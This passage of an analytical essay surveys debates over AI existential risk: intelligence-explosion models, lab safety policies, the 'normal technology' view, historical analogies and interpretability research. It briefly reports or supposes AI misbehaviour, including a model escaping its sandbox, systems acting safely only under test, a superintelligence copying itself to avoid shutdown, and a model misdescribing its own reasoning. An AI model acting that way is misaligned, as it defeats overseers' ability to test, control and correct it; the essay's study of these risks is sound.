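
dA/dt = k · A^γ, where γ = 1 + λ − β

λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and growth accelerates without limit. For computer chess, researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β at 0.83, give or take 0.15, which would mean a slowdown. Estimates in several other fields were mostly above 1 but too uncertain to show whether growth would accelerate. The model also leaves out the experiments that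 AI research needs, so it probably makes an explosion look easier than it is.

Developers could therefore face several generations of AI within months, even if each is only a modest advance on the last. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that AI would have to do much of the safety work as well. Their assumption rules out Bostrom's discontinuity in the sense of a large jump between generations, but it allows progress that would seem about as sudden to a government trying to pass a law.

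Testing and correcting AI as it is built can still work despite some surprises, if they are rare, fairly small and confined to a few abilities. An AI that suddenly became brilliant at one stage of a cyberattack would still have to manage the other stages.

Their evidence is respectable. A search through the history of technology found few jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Average scores on broad collections of AI tasks are also fairly predictable. One group predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed for the model itself. But another group's forecasts were off by up to 20 points for models trained with ten times as much computing power, which is a large error when judging whether a system is dangerous. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from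 guessing to scoring above 90% in one step. The two they describe involved increases in training computation of roughly ten times or more.

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score a test. Suppose an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. Its score is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each part right | Score on the test |
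|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The underlying skill improves steadily while the score rises sharply. A forecaster who measures the skill won't be surprised, which supports Shah and colleagues. They also find it reassuring that severe harm would usually require complicated plans, which an AI would have to perform reliably to carry out. But a plan with ten essential steps behaves like this test. An AI could go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding after a fairly small improvement, so developers need to track how well AI performs the individual steps and not wait for the first successful plan.

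### Faults have to show, and lessons have to carry over

Even smooth progress would help little if a system's faults stayed hidden. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic describes three kinds of world. In an optimistic one, existing safety methods are already nearly good enough. In an intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In a pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warns that the pessimistic world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, because people may struggle to spot the faults of a system more capable than they are, much as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

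Anthropic hoped that interpretability would help tell these worlds apart, since a model that passes even very hard tests might be safe or might only be behaving safely while it is tested. If the world turned out to be pessimistic, the company planned to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. The plan is sensible, but it works only if the alarm comes before the harm. That depends on how early dangerous behaviour appears in real systems, which is an empirical question.

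For this approach to work, the faults of one generation also have to resemble those of the next. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and it is wary of assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default. For example, tests that had worked for models doing shorter tasks missed what happened when its long-running model could keep trying for hours. OpenAI could still build on what it already knew about monitoring.

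Laboratories can't rely on trial and error for the gravest dangers because, as Shah and colleagues write, people cannot wait to see severe harm before deciding how to prevent it. They want developers to extrapolate from current systems, prepare for the abilities likely to appear over the next few rounds of scaling, and leave still more powerful systems for later. This plan is more careful than "build it and see", but it deliberately leaves out new risks from superintelligence, which worry Yudkowsky and Soares most. Shah and colleagues are betting that each generation will teach developers enough to plan for the next.

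### Would people use their chances to stop?

A popular argument for correction is that humanity would have to make a series of mistakes before AI could destroy it. People would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy and let it near weapons of mass destruction. They could refuse at any of these points, and Steven Pinker thinks they can deal with a doomsday computer simply by not building one. They could also switch the machine off if it became threatening.

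Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints for intervention argument. They doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. Blake Richards and colleagues had argued that such a system would protect people because it would depend on them, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system better than people at planning and persuasion would probably find other ways to get what it needed. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone could shut it down.

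Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined. The researchers doubt that companies that wouldn't pause then will do so when far more money is at stake.

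Someone at a laboratory could reply that this division into "before" and "after" assumes a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, there will be systems that can fool some people and break into some networks, and their failures will be hard to ignore. That is a fair answer to the worry about recognition, at least if those systems don't hide their abilities, but it doesn't address the worry about agreement. Gradual progress may even make agreement harder, because no single model will stand out as the obvious point to stop.

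### Who decides when testing ends?

A company that tests its own products also decides when it has tested them enough. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, complained that the company's 2025 statement tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, weak tests would make release more likely, because they would seldom produce evidence that strong.

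Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to adopting stricter safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability, and to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) says the old policy did some good. It pushed the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the capability thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected.

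Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Whatever the company's motives, this is a serious problem for testing and correcting AI as it is built, because developers can't correct each generation before the next if they don't find out in time what was wrong with it.

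Anthropic's other reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A made-up example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and two careless rivals have a 5% chance each. If these chances are independent, the total risk is

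1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 10.7%

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to about 9.8%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk from each rival above about 5.5%. That might happen if the careful company's research and example had been restraining its rivals. But a company that earns a great deal by carrying on has an obvious motive to believe that it restrains them.

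The new policy still provides for delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it will delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

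Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They point out that the old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without equivalent ones, and they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very expensive. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about a promise than to keep it on paper and break it in practice, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and that Anthropic will still mostly assess itself.

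According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. That conclusion goes too far, since the old policy did produce real safeguards. But Anthropic's reasoning implies that voluntary promises will fail when keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice. Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. Williams and Freund think the company should push harder for such regulation than it has.

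### If alignment can never be finished

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) challenges those on both sides who treat alignment as a problem with a solution. There may be no fixed target, because people disagree about what they want and change their minds, and AI can help change them. If living with AI makes people more willing to let it act alone, a system may meet a standard that it helped to lower.

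Suppose people do settle on a target. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it will always behave in a specified way. Even for simple neural networks, checking such a property can take impractically long. A finite number of tests can't settle the matter either, because there is no limit to the situations a system may meet. And rare failures add up:

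expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

Großmann also argues that aligned systems can do harm together. In one study, organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same ethical principles. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor similar ones showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A much simpler system provides a clearer example. When software sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, which makes the software send still more. This can happen even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

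If Großmann is right, it is a mistake to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, because the wait would never end. Waiting could also delay protections that people need now. But the mathematical results rule out only a method that works for every possible system, and the institute needs just one powerful system that people have good reason to trust. Großmann accepts that narrow versions of alignment may be achievable, and programmers can prove useful things about a particular program if they design it with the proof in mind. Nobody knows how to do this for a large trained network, so the institute's condition may be possible to meet but very far off.

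Großmann's argument fits the laboratories' belief that safety is continuous work, but it should also worry them, because a developer who corrects faults one at a time will never reach the last one. Much therefore depends on how bad the remaining failures can be. A hundred pieces of bad advice a day might be tolerable, but one failure that killed millions of people would not be, however many earlier uses had gone well. The laboratories also can't correct every kind of harm by improving their models. Shah and colleagues leave out of their plan the harms that arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact without any one of them being at fault, because preventing those often takes new norms or institutions. Großmann wants people to put much more effort into this work, by watching how AI affects society after its release and holding those who deploy it responsible for what it does.

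## The case that poorly understood technology is normal and manageable

The laboratories' approach leaves most safety work to developers, while other critics of the case for alarm give much more of it to the people who buy, use, insure and regulate AI. These critics think nobody has to solve alignment first, because societies have often learned to manage technology they didn't fully understand. The fullest statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

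In their black-box argument, Grace and colleagues treat AI as an exception to how people usually develop technology. Drug development is one reason to doubt this. Another, given in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding how they work. Brewers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive.

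These examples don't refute the argument, because AI doesn't have to be unique to be dangerous. A stronger objection is that a technology can be unusually risky without threatening all of humanity. If poor understanding triples the chance of an accident that kills fifty people, that is a good reason for inspections, but hardly a reason to fear extinction. To justify that fear, someone would also have to show that the harm could be vastly larger and that people couldn't stop it in time.

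There is also a question about how much understanding people need. The AI researcher who wrote *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* points out that engineers can get work out of an engine without knowing what each atom of gas is doing. They can use a high-level law instead:

pressure × volume = constant × amount of gas × temperature

The law works because a cylinder holds so many atoms that their differences average out. Developers have something similar for a language model's average error. But a single rare action by an AI agent can matter a great deal, and the agent's many harmless actions don't cancel it. Engineers don't need to fully understand a mechanism if they have a reliable higher-level law, but nobody yet has one for how an AI system will behave.

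### Steam boilers

Steam engines were pumping water out of British mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. People also knew little about why boilers burst. In 1848 the US Commissioner of Patents reported that 233 explosions on American steamboats since 1816 had killed about 2,500 people.

One popular theory of boiler explosions was that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this with federal money and found no support for it. A slow build-up of ordinary steam pressure could burst a boiler violently. Congress passed an inspection law in 1838, but it was too weak to achieve much. A stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test passenger steamboats' boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure, and required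 engineers to hold licences.

The explosions continued even then. The steamboat *Sultana* blew up in 1865, killing more than 1,100 people. The law didn't cover factories, and in 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for boilers in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915.

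Experience showed that boilers were dangerous, experiments helped explain why, and regulation made owners act on what engineers had learned. The general theory of heat played a fairly small part. This history supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who list steamboats among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. But the United States took decades to get good rules, and thousands of people died in the meantime.

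The inspectors also had an advantage that people testing AI lack. A boiler that holds at 150 pounds per square inch will probably hold at 100, and it behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Nobody knows how to test an AI agent at "one and a half times" the difficulty of everything it will meet, and a capable agent might behave differently during the test. Also, a boiler explosion in one city couldn't cause boilers in other cities to explode.

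### Aspirin and thalidomide

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but no one knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of substances called prostaglandins. In those 72 years, people safely took enormous numbers of tablets.

Yet aspirin had a rare danger that decades of use hadn't revealed. Around 1980, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, an illness that can damage the brain and liver of children recovering from a virus. Nobody fully understood the illness, but health officials warned parents, and the warnings worked. Reported cases in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987.

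A little statistics shows why a rare harm can escape notice. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, that suggests only that the risk is below about one in 1,000. If a million similar people take the drug, up to about 1,000 of them could have the side effect. The same limit applies to tests of AI, even if the test conditions match real use perfectly.

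Thalidomide did much more harm. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects. By then it had severely harmed more than 10,000 children around the world.

Few of those children were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. At the time, a new drug could go on sale if the agency didn't object within a set period. In 1962 Congress ended that arrangement and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. Researchers didn't identify the main protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010. Doctors now prescribe the drug for some blood cancers and for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against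 pregnancy.

Regulation came before theory here. But Kelsey protected Americans by making the company wait, so people who want to slow AI development could also use this example to argue that powerful AI should stay off the market until its makers produce good evidence that it is safe. That would be harder to arrange for AI than for drugs. A molecule stays the same during a five-year trial, but Anthropic found that more powerful models had appeared by the time a long trial of a model's biological abilities finished.

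The comparison with medicines is weaker still because AI models can be copied. Factories have to make every tablet, and a company can recall the ones it hasn't sold. Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, so a developer that publishes them can't get them back. But a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can repair every copy at once, which is far faster than getting a dangerous medicine out of people's homes.

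### The first jet airliner

The British de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

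The authorities then grounded the aircraft, and investigators in Farnborough put a whole fuselage in a tank and imitated flights by repeatedly filling the fuselage with water under pressure. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Each flight had slightly stretched the metal, and the repeated stretching eventually cracked it, a process called fatigue.

Engineers had known about metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, and de Havilland had tested for it conscientiously. Its test section survived about 18,000 simulated flights. But the company had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength, which inadvertently made the metal near the windows more resistant to cracking than it was in the aircraft the company sold. The test result was therefore more reassuring than it should have been.

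Crashes revealed the fault, and theory and experiment explained it. Regulators and manufacturers then made aircraft that could survive a crack in one part. Over the following decades, better engines, training and accident investigation made flying safer still. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculate that the worldwide death rate fell 39-fold, from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

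However, the world could easily do without the Comet while investigators worked. It might be much harder to shut down AI systems that run hospitals, banks and armies, as Christiano warned. AI agents could also do a great deal in the months that the Farnborough investigation took, and they might look for the places that inspectors have missed, which metal fatigue doesn't do.

The harm in all three examples was terrible but limited, and plenty of people survived to learn from each accident. The examples are therefore good evidence that people can make a poorly understood technology safer over time, but much weaker evidence about a technology whose first serious accident might leave nobody to learn from it.

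### Why AI might spread slowly enough to manage

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it is a tool people can keep control of without a technical breakthrough or drastic policies, and that its effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to be at least as important.

They reach this conclusion by separating four stages of what people often call "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and industries reorganise around them. The early stages can be very quick even if the later ones are not. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors brought little measurable gain in productivity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings, reorganise their staff and change how they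 hired and trained people before the motors made much difference.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Hospitals using a tool from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that it missed two thirds of cases. It had seemed accurate in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads, whereas AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

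Slow adoption would give regulators time to act, and poor safety can be bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They admit that the market doesn't always reward safety. Car crashes are usually obvious, but people still disagree about how much harm social media has done, so social media companies had less reason to make their products safe and regulators were slow to act.

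The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users determine how quickly AI spreads, not hospitals buying complicated software. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It also mentions the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people kept relying on it once it returned.

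The group's more important point is that AI can become dangerous without spreading through the whole economy. AI companies can immediately use their own models to build better ones, with little regulation, and governments and armies may start using them soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer the point about armies. They also say the speed of AI research matters little because harm comes from using AI rather than developing it. But a laboratory that sets agents to work on its own research is already using them, and OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox during internal use.

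Both sides may be right about different users, since a hospital can take ten years to adopt something that its doctors adopt in a week. The hospital's pace may matter more for productivity, but the danger of losing control of AI depends most on the fastest powerful user, so slow average adoption isn't very reassuring. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be quite unlike earlier technologies.

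### Control without knowing what the model wants

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, stop it automatically when something unusual happens, and make its actions reversible. They can inspect it before use and monitor it afterwards. For example, suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices, and the bank won't let it send more than £10,000 a day. If staff check the payments every two days, then

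largest loss = daily limit × days before someone notices = £20,000

This is true whether the agent is honest, confused or secretly hoping to rob the company, provided the limit holds and the staff notice.

The same reasoning applies to misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, where criminals trick people into giving up passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people better than a model designed to assess each user's intentions. They value alignment for reducing harmful output, but don't want safety to depend entirely on it.

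They also find the paperclip story unconvincing, because an AI would have to do well at smaller jobs before anyone put it in charge of something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. They call deception an engineering problem, and say developers can look for it inside the model and use other AI systems to help.

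The robot example is a fairly good answer to the worry that a machine will take instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the worry that it will pass the smaller tests because it understands what its owners want to see. For that danger, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on developers detecting the deception, or on outside controls working even if developers miss it.

AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level and could provide valuable time. It doubts that they would work against something much more capable. Ordinary computer security is enough against most criminals, it says, but not against a national intelligence service determined to target you. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

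Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI can become compared with people assisted by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can forecast and that the best forecasters are already near the limit. AI Futures Project accepts there must be a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved since the 1980s, as researchers found unusually good forecasters and better ways of combining their judgements.

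These predictions help address the complaint, discussed in the companion *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the theory is almost tautological, because they make it easier to test. If AI did become far better than any assisted team at persuasion, a limit that depends on staff refusing to raise it would be much less secure. The history of boilers, medicines and aircraft offers no precedent for controlling a machine that can argue with its inspector.

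### Transformative, but not unstoppable

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

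Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, among whom they count many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. For instance, AI companies may promise rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic, but ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by doing more of the testing on computers.

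They expect society to cope with AI partly because institutions are slow, which is in tension with their wish for many of those institutions to move faster. Some delay is waste, but some comes from reviewers like Frances Kelsey asking for more evidence. Reforms that produce the same evidence sooner would help, while reforms that only lower the standard of evidence would remove one of the protections they rely on.

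They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they doubt most measurements of it. Those measurements use tasks with easily checked answers, at which AI has improved very quickly. In their own open-ended test, leading agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve, as an early warning. This is a sensible addition to the earlier view. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected a fast takeoff, so they saw no need to imagine a world beyond the fairly advanced AI they described.

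Narayanan and Kapoor consider resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. It includes stronger computer security, early warning systems, compulsory reports of accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. They think such measures are worthwhile whatever happens with AI. They also favour some policies, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. Open release prevents a few companies from controlling everything and gives defenders good tools, but a model can't be recalled once it is released. They recommend going ahead cautiously with these policies and being ready to change course.

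### What follows from not knowing?

The economist Tyler Cowen goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody who saw the first printing presses could have foreseen what they would lead to, and that people are no better at foreseeing the effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific story about the future is unlikely, including the ones where AI kills everyone. He therefore thinks society should go ahead with AI, although he supports alignment research and has funded some.

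Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, and this would not be a good reason to relax. Listing 99 peaceful explanations wouldn't bring the danger down to 1%, because the explanations needn't be equally likely and anybody can make the list longer.

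Past cases don't settle the matter either, because people can choose different ones. Alexander suggests that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species arose and its predecessor disappeared. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time if it happened s times in n previous cases:

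chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The difficulty is deciding whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species. The record also makes inventions look slightly safer than they are, because nobody would be alive to count one that had killed everyone.

Cowen anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of calm that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, and China may build the technology if the United States holds back. This separate argument is better than his appeal to ignorance, but it depends on predictions about China and international cooperation, which his radical agnosticism should make him doubt.

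A reader quoted in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* adds that people can sometimes foresee a fault in a particular design even when they can't foresee a technology's long-term effects. For example, an engineer can say that a nuclear power station may melt down without claiming to know what will happen over the next century.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firm evidence of an extinction risk may come too late, but they don't want governments to act on poorly supported estimates of that risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can do neither, and their estimates differ enormously.

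*AI as Normal Technology* also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation probably won't remove the uncertainty.

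AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction is so sharp. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people thought a global outbreak was too speculative to worry about because it hadn't happened yet, and by the time they had proof, it was too late to prevent it.

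Governments can't really avoid making some judgement about the odds. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the measure would cut the chance of catastrophe, p, by a tenth. Its expected benefit is

0.1 × p × 1,000 = 100p

so it is worth having if p is above 1%. A government that rejects the measure on grounds of cost is acting as though p is lower than that, even if its ministers refuse to name a number. Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, defends forecasting of this kind in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) and thinks that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful for policy.

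But the calculation also assumes that the measure reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think some popular proposals might increase it. For example, if governments let only a few companies build powerful models, a single leak or a fault in one widely used model could do more harm. If a policy could either raise or lower the risk, a higher estimate of p makes it more urgent to find out which it does, but doesn't determine whether to adopt it.

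Uncertainty doesn't support confident predictions of doom either. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and he says that anyone with a definite estimate, high or low, needs a specific case for it. This applies to both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of more than 90% and Cowen's "distant possibility". People who learn that they know less than they thought should usually make their estimates less extreme.

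There is an exception when success would be surprising in itself. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023), by Lauro Langosco, whose team trained the key-collecting agent, partly defends confident pessimism by distinguishing technologies that work by default from those that fail by default. Modern aircraft are in the first group, since a disaster usually requires several independent failures at once. An amateur's first home-made rocket is in the second, and knowing nothing about rockets is no reason to give it even odds of reaching orbit.

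Aircraft became as safe as they are now only after many crashes. If powerful AI fails by default, people will have to learn similar lessons from failures they can survive.

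## How well developers can explain and predict what training produces

Whether powerful AI fails by default depends on what it learns in training, and developers want to know this before anyone relies on the system. They could work out the mechanism behind its behaviour, or learn which kinds of training produce which kinds of behaviour. Researchers have made progress on both since 2024, but have also had some unpleasant surprises.

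### Turning numbers into concepts

As a language model processes text, each layer passes the next a long list of numbers called activations. These lists are hard to interpret because most of the network's units, or neurons, have many unrelated functions. The usual explanation, as Amodei describes it, is superposition, in which a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

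Researchers try to undo this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a dictionary of patterns called features. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength f that is zero or more:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Its training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder leaves nearly all the strengths at zero. If 50 features out of a million are active on a particular word, a person can read 50 labels, but someone first has to work out each label by looking at the texts that activate the feature. Anthropic's researchers found features for hesitation and for kinds of music that express discontent. When they increased the strength of the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

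Researchers can follow some of a model's steps by tracing how its features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not simply recalling a memorised answer. To test this account, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". Even for this easy question, they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route.

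The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One group of features computed the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. A model's description of how it reached an answer can therefore be wrong even for harmless arithmetic.

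### How much these methods explain

Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a large model's behaviour they can explain. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts. That figure doesn't translate directly into a share of behaviour, because the features researchers find first are probably the common ones.

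Other measures of how much researchers can explain are also modest. Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of the mechanism. A substitute model built from features that people can interpret chose the same next word as the original about half the time. In 2024, OpenAI researchers made a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the activations at one point in the network with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

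In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed for a near-complete account of how models work. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. The error in rebuilding activations showed no sign of going away. The team had predicted that a classifier built from features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may take over some of its work, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part normally did. Agents also now use tools and take long series of actions, so researchers have much more to trace.

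The team now prefers tasks where failure would be obvious, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. It also thinks partial understanding is often useful. For example, Anthropic's researchers weakened one model's ability to recognise when it was being tested by subtracting a single pattern from its activations, while knowing little else about how the model worked. The team doesn't rule out reverse-engineering a model completely, but treats this as one of several approaches that might work.

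A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that read a model's activations and investigations into why a model misbehaved. The team changed direction partly because it saw the need as urgent. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

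In April 2025 Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan for AI models that would reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. He strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In an exercise that had encouraged him, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

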